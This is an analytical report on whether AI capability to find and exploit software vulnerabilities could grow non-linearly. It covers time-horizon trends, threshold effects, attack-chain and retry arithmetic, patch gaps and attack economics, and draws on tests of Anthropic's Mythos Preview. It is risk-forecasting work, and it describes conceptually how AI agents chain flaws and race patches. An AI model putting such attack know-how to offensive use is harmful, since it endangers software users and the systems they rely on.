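# Could AI make finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities grow non-linearly? Mechanisms, measurements and forecasts

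## What non-linear growth would mean for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability to achieve a specific effect, such as running commands on someone else's computer. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits used to be work for a fairly small number of specialists, but AI models now do both. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that a model from the AI company Anthropic could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

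People who follow this work disagree about the shape of the improvement, partly because "non-linear" covers at least four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. Ability can grow exponentially at a steady rate. A single model can perform well above the trend set by earlier models. Success on one task can quickly go from rare to routine. And attackers can start to exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders fix them, however ability is growing.

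### From a flaw to a break-in

In an invented example, a shop lets customers upload photographs of damaged goods, and a program on its server shrinks each picture before storing it. Each file begins with the picture's size. The program reserves that much memory but never checks whether the picture fits, and this missing check is the vulnerability. Ordinary photographs cause no trouble, but if a file gives a small size and contains too much data, the extra data runs past the end of the reserved memory and the program crashes.

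Somebody has to notice the missing check. They might find it by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and waiting for a crash, or by reading the code. The two methods do not catch the same flaws, and some flaws escape both. Carlini and colleagues describe one in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. The missing check is a zero-day as long as the maintainers of the shop's picture program do not know about it.

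An exploit for it would be a picture file that makes the server run the attacker's commands. Many bugs that cause crashes can't easily be used this way. The FFmpeg flaw, for example, crashes the program, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits as separate capabilities, and a model can improve at one much faster than at the other.

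A working exploit is only part of an intrusion. The attacker must first find a shop that runs the program. After getting in, the attacker must reach the machine that holds the customer records and copy them before anyone notices. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a chain from reconnaissance, through exploitation, to the attacker's final objective.

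Suppose the maintainers then learn of the flaw and publish a patch. The flaw is now an N-day, meaning that it is public but still present on every server without the fix. Security researchers call the delay between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap. This period is dangerous because the patch shows where the flaw is, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*.

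A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when the software around it, called the scaffold, lets it run commands, read the results and choose a next step. Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code, form guesses and test them. To save effort, they first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, then assigned separate copies of the model to different files. A final copy judged whether each report was real and worth attention.

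How long an agent can work on one attempt depends on its token budget, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it may read and write. This budget considerably affects test results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

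### Steady exponential growth

Evaluators usually measure growth in AI capability by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, in its test setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The scale is rough because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

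If the horizon grows exponentially, it follows the formula

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/D)

where h0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time in months. Take a starting horizon of one hour and D = 4.7, AISI's estimate for cyber tasks in February 2026. The horizon reaches two hours after 4.7 months, almost six hours after a year and about 34 hours after two years. Someone who thinks in hours will see ever larger leaps. Someone who plots the same numbers on a logarithmic scale will see a straight line, with no moment at which anything changed.

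There is a simple account of why a horizon might behave like this. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, set out a model in which a task consists of n independent steps and the agent fails each step with probability ε. The longest task that it completes with probability q then has

n = log(q) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(q) / ε

steps, using natural logarithms. With a 1% error rate and a 50% success target, that comes to 69 steps. Halve the error rate and it comes to 138. So the horizon grows as the inverse of the error rate. Errors tend to fall as a power of the computing power that goes into training, and companies have increased that computing power exponentially, which gives a horizon that rises exponentially in time. The independence of the steps is the weak point of the model, because a real agent can notice a mistake and go back.

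We would have evidence of steady exponential growth if an exponential curve fit results from models released over a few years better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes less time than the one before. *Think Fast* (2026) compared these curves for tasks that models solve without writing out their reasoning. The exponential was the more natural fit, and the doubling time changed little when the researchers left out any single model. With only a handful of models over a year or so, the three curves are too similar for this test to distinguish them.

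### A trend break

A trend break is a result well above what the earlier curve predicted. Its size is easiest to grasp as a lead in time:

months ahead = D × log2(observed / predicted)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the prediction and the result, and multiplying it by D gives the lead in months. With D = 4.7, a model whose horizon is four times the predicted one is two doublings ahead, or 9.4 months. Epoch AI also measured a lead in months, estimating that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend on a combined index of cyber benchmarks, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

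The answer depends heavily on the choice of D, so two analysts can report the same data accurately and still disagree by more than a year. Suppose the best model had a horizon of one hour a year ago and a new one reaches 23.5 hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the expected horizon today is 5.9 hours, so the new model is 9.4 months ahead of the trend. With a doubling time of 8 months, which was AISI's estimate in November 2025, the expected horizon is only 2.8 hours, which puts the same model 24 months ahead.

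*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures sudden advances in past technologies by how many years the progress would have taken at the old rate, minus the years it actually took. For example, suppose a quantity had been rising by two units a year, then went from 600 to 800 in five years. That increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The earlier trend in this example is linear, so a discontinuity does not require exponential growth.

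In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts classed a jump as moderate if it equalled at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and as large if it equalled at least a hundred. These thresholds are too high to be useful for cyber capability. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a ten-year lead would mean a horizon nearly fifty million times the predicted one. Two of its other rules are more suitable. AI Impacts called a break robust only where a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend, since a new point above a sparse or noisy series is unsurprising. It also generally recognised a new, faster trend only at the third point. One model far above the line is thus evidence of a break, but it takes results from later models to tell whether growth falls back to the old curve, continues in parallel above it, or gets steeper.

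### A threshold effect on a fixed task

The table shows how success on a single task would change if the trend were perfectly smooth. The horizon at 50% success is assumed to start at one hour and double every 4.7 months, and the risk of failure is assumed to be constant throughout the work, as in the model of independent steps. The probability of success on a task that takes an expert eight hours is then 0.5^(8/h), where h is the horizon in hours.

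| Months elapsed | Time horizon at 50% success | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0.4% |
| 4.7 | 2 hours | 6% |
| 9.4 | 4 hours | 25% |
| 14.1 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 18.8 | 16 hours | 71% |
| 23.5 | 32 hours | 84% |

A tester who made ten attempts at the start would almost certainly record ten failures and might conclude that models cannot do the task. Fourteen months later, half the attempts succeed. This is a threshold effect, in which a modest change in the underlying ability sharply changes success on a fixed task. It occurs here even though no model in the table is ahead of trend. A trend break can also leave success on a task almost unchanged. A model with a four-hour horizon when the curve predicted one hour is 9.4 months ahead of trend, but it would still fail almost every time at a 100-hour task.

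A strict pass mark sharpens the effect further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines reported ability as the probability that a hidden score Z exceeds a mark τ, so reported ability can jump from 0 to 1 while Z rises gradually. This bears on an older debate about language models in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring had produced the jumps in measured ability.

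The reply explains some cases but not others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, including the probability a model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply once the model's error in predicting its training text fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which surveys the later work, also finds sharp transitions that remain when the metric changes.

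This suggests scoring partial progress on security tasks. In the shop example, an evaluator could record whether the agent found the missing check, caused the crash on demand, and ran commands on the server. If the partial scores climb steadily from model to model while complete exploits suddenly appear, the evaluator has found a threshold effect. If the partial scores also jump, and by more than the time between the models explains, a trend break is the better explanation.

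The same model can succeed more often when it is given more tokens. AISI notes that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a threshold that matters for risk.

### A tipping point in harm

The last meaning compares the speed of attack with the speed of repair. For the Firefox flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied, fixes appeared in the public source code a median of 19 days before they were released to users. Suppose attackers need 40 days to write an exploit from such a fix, then 20, then 10, as their tools steadily improve. A user who updates on the day of release is safe when the exploit takes 40 or 20 days, but is exposed for nine days when it takes 10. The tools improved as regularly as before, but this user became exposed because writing the exploit now took less time than releasing the fix.

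Once attackers can build an exploit before the fix is released, extra speed matters less. Mythos Preview produced its first working Firefox exploit in just under an hour, 18 days before the release that contained the fix. Cutting that hour to a minute would hardly lengthen the exposure. But the number of attackers could still grow, as could the number of flaws each can process at once. Xiao and colleagues also point out that attackers in a real campaign must find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

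AI can also find vulnerabilities faster than maintainers fix them. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Carlini and colleagues had found with Mythos Preview. Some of that backlog existed because the researchers had people validate reports before sending them to maintainers.

Harm can reach such a point even if the best models stop improving, because older abilities spread. In July 2026, AISI reported that recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Fogelson and colleagues give reproducing a known software vulnerability as an example of an ability whose harm may largely arrive once models pass a fixed level. For such an ability, the date when cheap models reach that level may matter more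 than how far ahead the best model is. Conversely, a large trend break may do little damage if the developer restricts access and vendors patch faster. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has for example moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly.

Only data from outside the laboratory, not benchmarks, could establish a tipping point of this kind. Researchers would need to track the time from patch to first attack, the share of systems still unpatched when that attack occurs, and the number of successful intrusions. They would have to do so for long enough to rule out better detection as the cause of any change.

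### How the metric and the test calendar shape a jump

Whether a discontinuity appears depends first on what the evaluator counts. Xiao and colleagues gave several models the same 18 Firefox patches. Claude Opus 4.8 could trigger crashes with 11 of the flaws and Mythos Preview with 14, a moderate increase, but Opus 4.8 produced only 2 working exploits while Mythos Preview produced 8. Counts of vulnerabilities found in the world are even harder to interpret because they rise with spending as well as skill, so they are evidence of ability only if the search budget stays fixed. Epoch AI could not rule out increased spending as the explanation for a spike in published flaws in the spring of 2026.

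Test settings matter about as much as the choice of task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated time horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that increase equals 13 months of apparent progress from changing one setting. The fitted trend for the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so D depends partly on the test settings.

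The timing of tests also affects how growth appears. Suppose evaluators test one model in January and the next 9.4 months later, and find that the horizon has quadrupled. The chart shows a steep jump, but with D = 4.7 the new model is exactly on trend. If ability had instead stayed flat for nine months and then quadrupled within a fortnight, the two tests would give the same two points and the formula would again return zero months ahead. Only someone who had tested every month would know that the growth had come all at once. Version names can hide changes as well. AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Mythos Preview, and the newer one completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. An apparent leap between two releases may have been several smaller steps inside a company, where no outside tester was measuring.

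## How gradual improvement could produce sudden jumps in attack capability

Small, regular gains in a model's skill can suddenly change what an attacker achieves. This could happen through long chains of steps, repeated attempts, combinations of minor flaws, falling costs, or AI helping to develop better AI. Researchers have tested the arithmetic of chains and repeated attempts, though mostly outside cybersecurity. Individual cases show that models can combine flaws. The argument from falling costs is economically plausible but has been measured little, and the argument that AI will speed up its own development is still conjecture.

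### Chains of steps

If an attack has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability p^n. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it would complete about 19%, and at 99% about 72%. A modest improvement on each step can therefore turn an attack that almost always fails into one that usually works.

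*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to show that progress on short tasks can slow while the length of task an agent can complete grows exponentially. Suppose an agent completes a one-step task half the time. To complete tasks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps half the time, it needs an accuracy per step of 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Each doubling needs a smaller gain than the last, so scores on a single-step benchmark would appear to flatten.

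Another test in the same paper needed no planning. Each model received a list that paired words with numbers, and had to add up the numbers for the words it was then given. GPT-5 could process 2,176 words in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could process 432. If errors were independent, accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per word would produce this fivefold gap.

The formula also limits how sudden the change can be. Suppose the error rate per step halves every 4.7 months, in line with AISI's doubling time from February 2026. Success on the whole chain then rises from 10% to 50% in about eight months, whether the chain has 32 steps or 320, though the rise starts later for the longer chain. Chains can therefore explain a large change over a few model releases, but a large change within weeks would also require a jump in skill on the individual steps.

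If the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, instead of failing at the first one, each step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). The table keeps first-try accuracy, p, at 90% and changes only r.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success per step | Success on 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 3% |
| 50% | 95% | 19% |
| 80% | 98% | 52% |
| 90% | 99% | 72% |

An agent could thus go from almost certain failure to likely success just by getting better at recovering from mistakes. Some evidence suggests that models have improved in this way. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR compared transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much more often, while older ones repeated actions that had not worked. Sinha and colleagues found that when they planted errors in a model's earlier answers, the model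 made more errors later, and that larger models were no better in this respect. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, so one change in training seems to have removed it.

It is less clear how well agents recover from mistakes during a long task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's data roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Under that rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and Ord took the fit as a sign that agents recover poorly. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve in which the risk falls as a task goes on, and falls faster for humans. This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-risk hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

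Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that neither curve can settle the matter. Some tasks are easy for their length, and these make up most of the long tasks that agents complete. The average risk can therefore seem to fall with length even if it is constant within every task. Zhao looked instead at repeated runs of the same task and found no evidence of a decline. For five leading models in one METR data release, the results suggested that the risk rises during a task, but this depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

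Real attacks also have steps of very unequal difficulty. If 31 steps each succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 20% of the time, the whole chain succeeds in about 15% of attempts. If a model improves to 99% on the hard step, the chain succeeds in about 72% of attempts, while average accuracy per step rises only from 96.5% to 99%. Such a jump could come with a single model release and would be hard to predict from the average. Mistakes may also be harder to repair in real attacks than in tests. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

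### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2%, ten attempts give an 18% chance and a hundred give 87%. An evaluator who tries ten times will therefore probably see only failures on a task that an attacker with a hundred tries would probably complete. The attacker can go from ten tries to a hundred in a day by spending more, so this kind of jump doesn't need a new model.

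An attacker who makes many attempts needs a quick way to tell which one worked. Suppose the attacker has a copy of the program a shop uses to handle pictures, and a hundred picture files that might exploit it. A script can feed each file to the program and check whether a harmless test command ran. Without that check, someone would have to study all hundred files, even though about 98 of them are useless.

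*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found the same dependence on checking in other fields. On a set of software problems with automatic tests, an older coding model solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. Without automatic checks, common methods of choosing among the answers stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

The formula can also be very misleading, as it is for these figures. If every problem had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each try, 250 tries would have solved practically all of them, yet 44% remained unsolved. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why. On any single problem, the chance of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of tries. Across a whole set, the average failure rate falls much more slowly because a few problems have tiny success rates. For example, suppose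 each attempt has a 4% chance of success against half of the targets and no chance against the other half. The average success rate is 2%, as before, but a hundred tries per target break into only 49% of them, and more tries can never raise that above 50%.

Attempts by one model also tend to fail in the same way. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), models could keep submitting answers but weren't told whether they were right. On four of five benchmarks, over 90% of runs ended because the model had started repeating essentially the same answer.

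Feedback on whether an answer was correct raised the gain from further submissions from 9 to 25 percentage points on a set of expert-knowledge questions, but made no significant difference on three of the other four benchmarks. Splitting a fixed token budget among ten separate runs added 28 points on medical questions, but only about 3 each on software engineering and advanced mathematics, where each run needs time to make progress. None of these five benchmarks covered security. On a separate set of 71 security challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

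Attackers can vary their attempts by pointing each one at a different part of the program, as Carlini and colleagues did when they assigned copies of Mythos Preview to different files. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that 1,000 runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost about $20,000, or about $20 each, and found several flaws, one of them 27 years old. At that price, an attacker can afford many failed runs for each one that finds a flaw.

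Retries are much less useful against a live network. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The chance of ever getting in is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29%

where d is the chance that a failure leads to detection. No budget can raise that figure. Repeated attempts should therefore do more for finding flaws and writing exploits, which attackers can practise on their own machines, than for moving through a network that someone is watching.

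### Combining minor flaws

A vulnerability can be almost harmless alone. It might reveal only a little information, or be usable only after an attacker has got past another protection. Several such flaws together can give an attacker full control. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that used four vulnerabilities to break out of both layers of isolation around a web browser. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say they were most worried in Anthropic's internal tests by the model's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

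Suppose an attack on some product needs four different kinds of flaw, and a model finds each kind independently with probability q. It then finds all four with probability q^4, which is about 1% when q is 30%, 13% when q is 60%, and 66% when q is 90%. An attacker can also accumulate flaws, holding three of the four until a model finds the last one. Three minor flaws that maintainers had little reason to fix quickly then become part of a serious attack.

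The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of flaws. Ten flaws make 210 possible sets of four, and twenty make 4,845, so doubling the number of flaws multiplies the number of sets by about 23. But nearly all of these sets are useless, because the flaws have to be in the same system and each has to provide what the next one requires. Defenders also benefit somewhat from long combinations, since fixing any one of the four flaws breaks the attack. Anthropic's example shows that a model can combine flaws, but it isn't evidence of whether serious attacks will increase faster than the flaws themselves.

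### Cost thresholds

A criminal who wants money has reason to attack when

chance of success × gain > cost of the attack

Skilled labour has kept that cost high. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Withers (2025) writes that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that AI lowers the cost and expertise required by compressing tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits into fewer steps.

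As attacks get cheaper, more targets become profitable, but not necessarily all at once. If there are ten times as many targets worth $1,000 as targets worth $10,000, and so on down the scale, a tenfold fall in cost makes ten times as many targets profitable, but the number rises smoothly as the cost falls. A jump requires many targets to become profitable at about the same cost. For instance, if 100,000 small firms each offer an expected gain of around $500, a fall in the cost per attack from $600 to $400 makes them all worth attacking.

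Shared software can create such a cluster. Suppose 50,000 shops use the flawed picture program, and once an exploit exists, attacking each shop costs $1 and brings in an expected $5. Attacking all of them would earn an expected $200,000 before the cost of developing the exploit. If development costs $300,000, the shops are safe from attackers who care only about profit. If AI cuts that cost to $150,000, all 50,000 shops become profitable targets at once.

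How far costs have fallen is disputed. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) calculated from AISI's results for Mythos Preview that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, faster and more reliably at April 2026 prices. Even if that was correct, it may change, and an attacker who can't hire an expert may use AI anyway. Withers points out that the most capable uses of AI need more and more computing power. This could still favour attackers, because they can concentrate their spending on one weak point while defenders have to cover everything.

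The inequality also leaves out deterrents that AI may barely change, such as the expense of laundering the proceeds and the risk of prison. It doesn't describe governments either, which may attack for reasons other than money. To establish that a threshold had been crossed, researchers would need to see attackers move into kinds of target they had previously ignored, and rule out other reasons for the shift.

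### Feedback

AI could also speed up the work that improves AI. A one-time speedup, such as a doubling of the pace of research, would cut the doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.4, and growth would still be exponential. Growth would become faster than exponential only if each advance shortened the time to the next. If every doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 4.7 months, the time horizon would pass any finite length within 47 months. That is impossible, so doubling times would have to stop shrinking at this rate at some point, but growth could be very fast before then.

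Security work suits this kind of loop in one respect. Withers notes that computers can often automatically score attempts to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and do so at scale, which gives developers a strong training signal. Better models might then build more training tasks or write better tools for the next model. Each step is plausible, but the loop accelerates only if AI's help grows faster than the remaining work gets harder.

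In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Philip Fox describes AI companies' plans to have models improve their own design, and says the size of the resulting speed-up is debatable. If this self-improvement made each doubling of capability faster than the last, growth would be hyperbolic. *Think Fast* found a hyperbola a less natural fit than an exponential, though not for long cyber tasks.

### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

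*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses what is in effect the chain formula to dispute Wei and colleagues' account of emergent abilities. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and the scorer accepts only a fully correct answer of L digits, the score is about p^L, which can rise sharply while p improves smoothly.

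"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden improvements depend on how answers are scored, using arithmetic by GPT-3 models. Improvement looked sudden when an answer had to be perfect, but gradual when the score counted how many parts of the answer were wrong. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to have no ability did better than chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

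Scoring doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already scored three tasks with partial credit, and the jumps remained. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random starting point of their training. On an addition task, the models' results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, so the split did not come from a strict pass mark alone. An October 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

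For attacks, though, the strict pass mark is often the right one, because a picture file that does nine-tenths of what an exploit must do gives the attacker no control of the server. Working exploits, and the harm they cause, could therefore appear suddenly even if models improve smoothly and a partial score would have risen gradually. The objection by Schaeffer and colleagues is a good reason to doubt that a model has changed in kind, but it gives little reason to expect harm to grow smoothly.

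Attacks that only partly succeed can also do harm. A file that only crashes the picture program can still disrupt the shop's business, and an intruder who never reaches the customer records may sell their access to someone else. The more often partial success causes harm, the more gradually harm should rise with ability.

### Mythos Preview as a threshold effect

Fox argues that Mythos Preview demonstrates "a dangerous threshold effect". Fox says cyber risk from leading models had been building for years, while people ignored it or pointed out that there was no evidence of real-world impact. That response seemed reasonable until a model could find and exploit flaws in major software. Fox allows that Mythos may have been "on trend", but says this would only show how steep the trend is.

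Some of Fox's reasons address whether the danger was real, not how it arose. Fox cites the concern of AISI and of Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, and argues that a company would be unlikely to give up revenue from an expensive model just for publicity. These are fair replies to the charge of hype, but careful people would have reacted the same way to a trend break as to a threshold effect, so we can't use their reaction to distinguish the two. Fox also observes that the advance fits the rapid progress of AI in general, and in coding especially. This is more relevant, since a threshold effect requires the underlying ability to stay on its earlier curve.

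Test results support the threshold reading more directly. Bowley notes that Mythos Preview was broadly on trend in AISI's individual security challenges but stood out in the long simulated attack, as the chain formula would predict. The Firefox tests by Xiao and colleagues show a similar pattern, with working exploits increasing far more than crashes. These results would also fit an abrupt advance in one difficult skill, such as turning a crash into control of the program. Cheng and colleagues are closer to this view, calling the model's ability to develop exploits a step-change over earlier models.

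## Why discovery could slow down or stay on a smooth curve

Even if Mythos Preview crossed a threshold, growth may not stay fast. New vulnerabilities could get harder to find once the easy ones are gone, and old software could run short of serious flaws. Cyber skill might also simply rise with models' general ability. The first two limits apply mainly to finding flaws, much less to writing exploits or breaking into live networks.

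### Diminishing returns

The clearest measurements come from fuzzing. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used more than four years of processor time to test almost 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers. They wanted to estimate how many more flaws a fuzzer would find in the same time if it had more machines. They assumed that twice the machines would produce twice the inputs per minute and rescaled their recorded times to match, rather than running thousands of machines. Because this ignores the overhead of coordinating machines, their results are optimistic.

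With more machines, fuzzing found the same flaws much faster. On 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. Finding new flaws took far more computing, because each doubling of the machines added only about the same number of flaws as the doubling before. A straight line on a logarithmic scale explained at least 97% of the variation. Code coverage, the share of a program that the fuzzer has reached, can follow a similar pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew roughly logarithmically.

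To explain this, Böhme and Falk treat fuzzing as drawing inputs at random. If a share p_i of all inputs triggers flaw i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers the first flaw, one in 2,000 the second, one in 4,000 the third, and so on. Doubling the number of inputs tested then lets testers find roughly one more flaw. This pattern fails if only one flaw is left, or if all flaws are equally easy to find.

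If F is the number of flaws found and E is the effort, the relationship is

F = a + b × log2(E)

where b is the number of flaws that each doubling of effort adds. Now let effort double every T months. The logarithm cancels the exponential, and F rises by b every T months. With b = 10 and T = 6, the searchers find 20 flaws a year, every year. After five years they are spending 1,024 times as much effort as at the start and still finding 20 a year. For discoveries to accelerate, effort would have to grow faster than exponentially, or the search method would have to improve.

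Something like this rule probably holds when a single model gets more runs. AISI found the same logarithmic shape, with each doubling of the token budget adding about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. However, AISI measured success on set tasks, not the discovery of new flaws in real software.

Böhme and Falk's curve assumes that the fuzzer stays the same, so it doesn't account for a switch to a better model. One practitioner who commented on their results pointed out that better tools can cut the effort of finding a given flaw by orders of magnitude. In the formula, a better tool raises p_i for flaws that were almost out of reach. For example, reading the code exposed the FFmpeg flaw that fuzzers had missed for 16 years despite trying huge numbers of random inputs. A series of better models could therefore produce repeated bursts of discoveries, each with its own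 diminishing returns. Even with a fixed fuzzer, coverage in one of the programs Böhme and Falk tested suddenly started to rise faster partway through the test and then settled on a new straight line.

The rate at which people find flaws also seems to fall more slowly than the rate for fuzzers. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the discovery rate as falling with time as a power law, t^(−α). In experiments, α was between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzing, but only about 0.4 for people in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. If both groups found 100 flaws in the first month, then after a year the fuzzers would be finding less than one a month and the people 37. After ten years, the people would still be finding 15 a month.

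Models that reason about code may be more like the bounty hunters, in which case their discovery rate would fall slowly. But copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, while a bounty programme draws on many people who think differently. That variety seems to matter. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) describes an earlier study of six fuzzed projects, which concluded that developers facing falling discovery rates needed the help of outside hackers.

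### A finite stock of flaws

Timothée Chauvin, who worked with Epoch AI on its article about Mythos Preview, describes the traditional search for vulnerabilities as sparse sampling. Defenders and attackers each examine a small part of all the software in use, so they mostly find different flaws. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders haven't also found. With dense sampling, where defenders independently find 80% of all flaws, attackers could use only 20% of the flaws they find, compared with 95% if defenders find 5%.

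Attackers get better tools too. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share x of them. Attackers can then use the 1,000 × x × (1 − x) flaws that they found and defenders missed.

| Share each side finds | Flaws attackers find | Flaws attackers can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 48 |
| 20% | 200 | 160 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 80% | 800 | 160 |
| 95% | 950 | 48 |

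On these assumptions, better tools help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and hurt them after that. The table understates what attackers can exploit, because a flaw stays usable until people install the patch. But it may overstate how many flaws only attackers find, because Chauvin expects two sides using the same model on the same code to find many of the same flaws.

Sampling seems to have been sparse until recently. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI vulnerability research, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. There are now some signs of change. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within six weeks of each other. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

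Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods such as fuzzing, had probably found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. Much of that review was under Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected partners access to the model. If the estimate is right, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code. Chauvin reasons that nobody had searched most of the code before, and that severe flaws are often easy to spot for someone reading the right lines. The main exceptions are some memory errors, flaws that depend on the exact timing of events, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. Chauvin calls the figure a best guess and accepts that it is also reasonable to expect each generation of models to find subtler flaws.

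Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the optimistic case that "the defects are finite". Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla had seen none that an elite human researcher could not have found. But an earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to only 22 security fixes, in Firefox 148. That scan was far from complete, and the later one could be too. The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the change of model, because the two searches may have differed in effort.

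Ecologists estimate how many fish they haven't caught by taking two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. If two searches of a program found 100 flaws each and 80 were the same, this method would put the total at 100 × 100 / 80 = 125. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, explains why the method doesn't work for fuzzing. It is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and the two searches are not independent. The lack of independence would probably affect searches by AI models too. If two models both find the easy flaws and miss the subtle ones, the large overlap makes the estimated number of undiscovered flaws too low.

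### Whether code runs out of flaws

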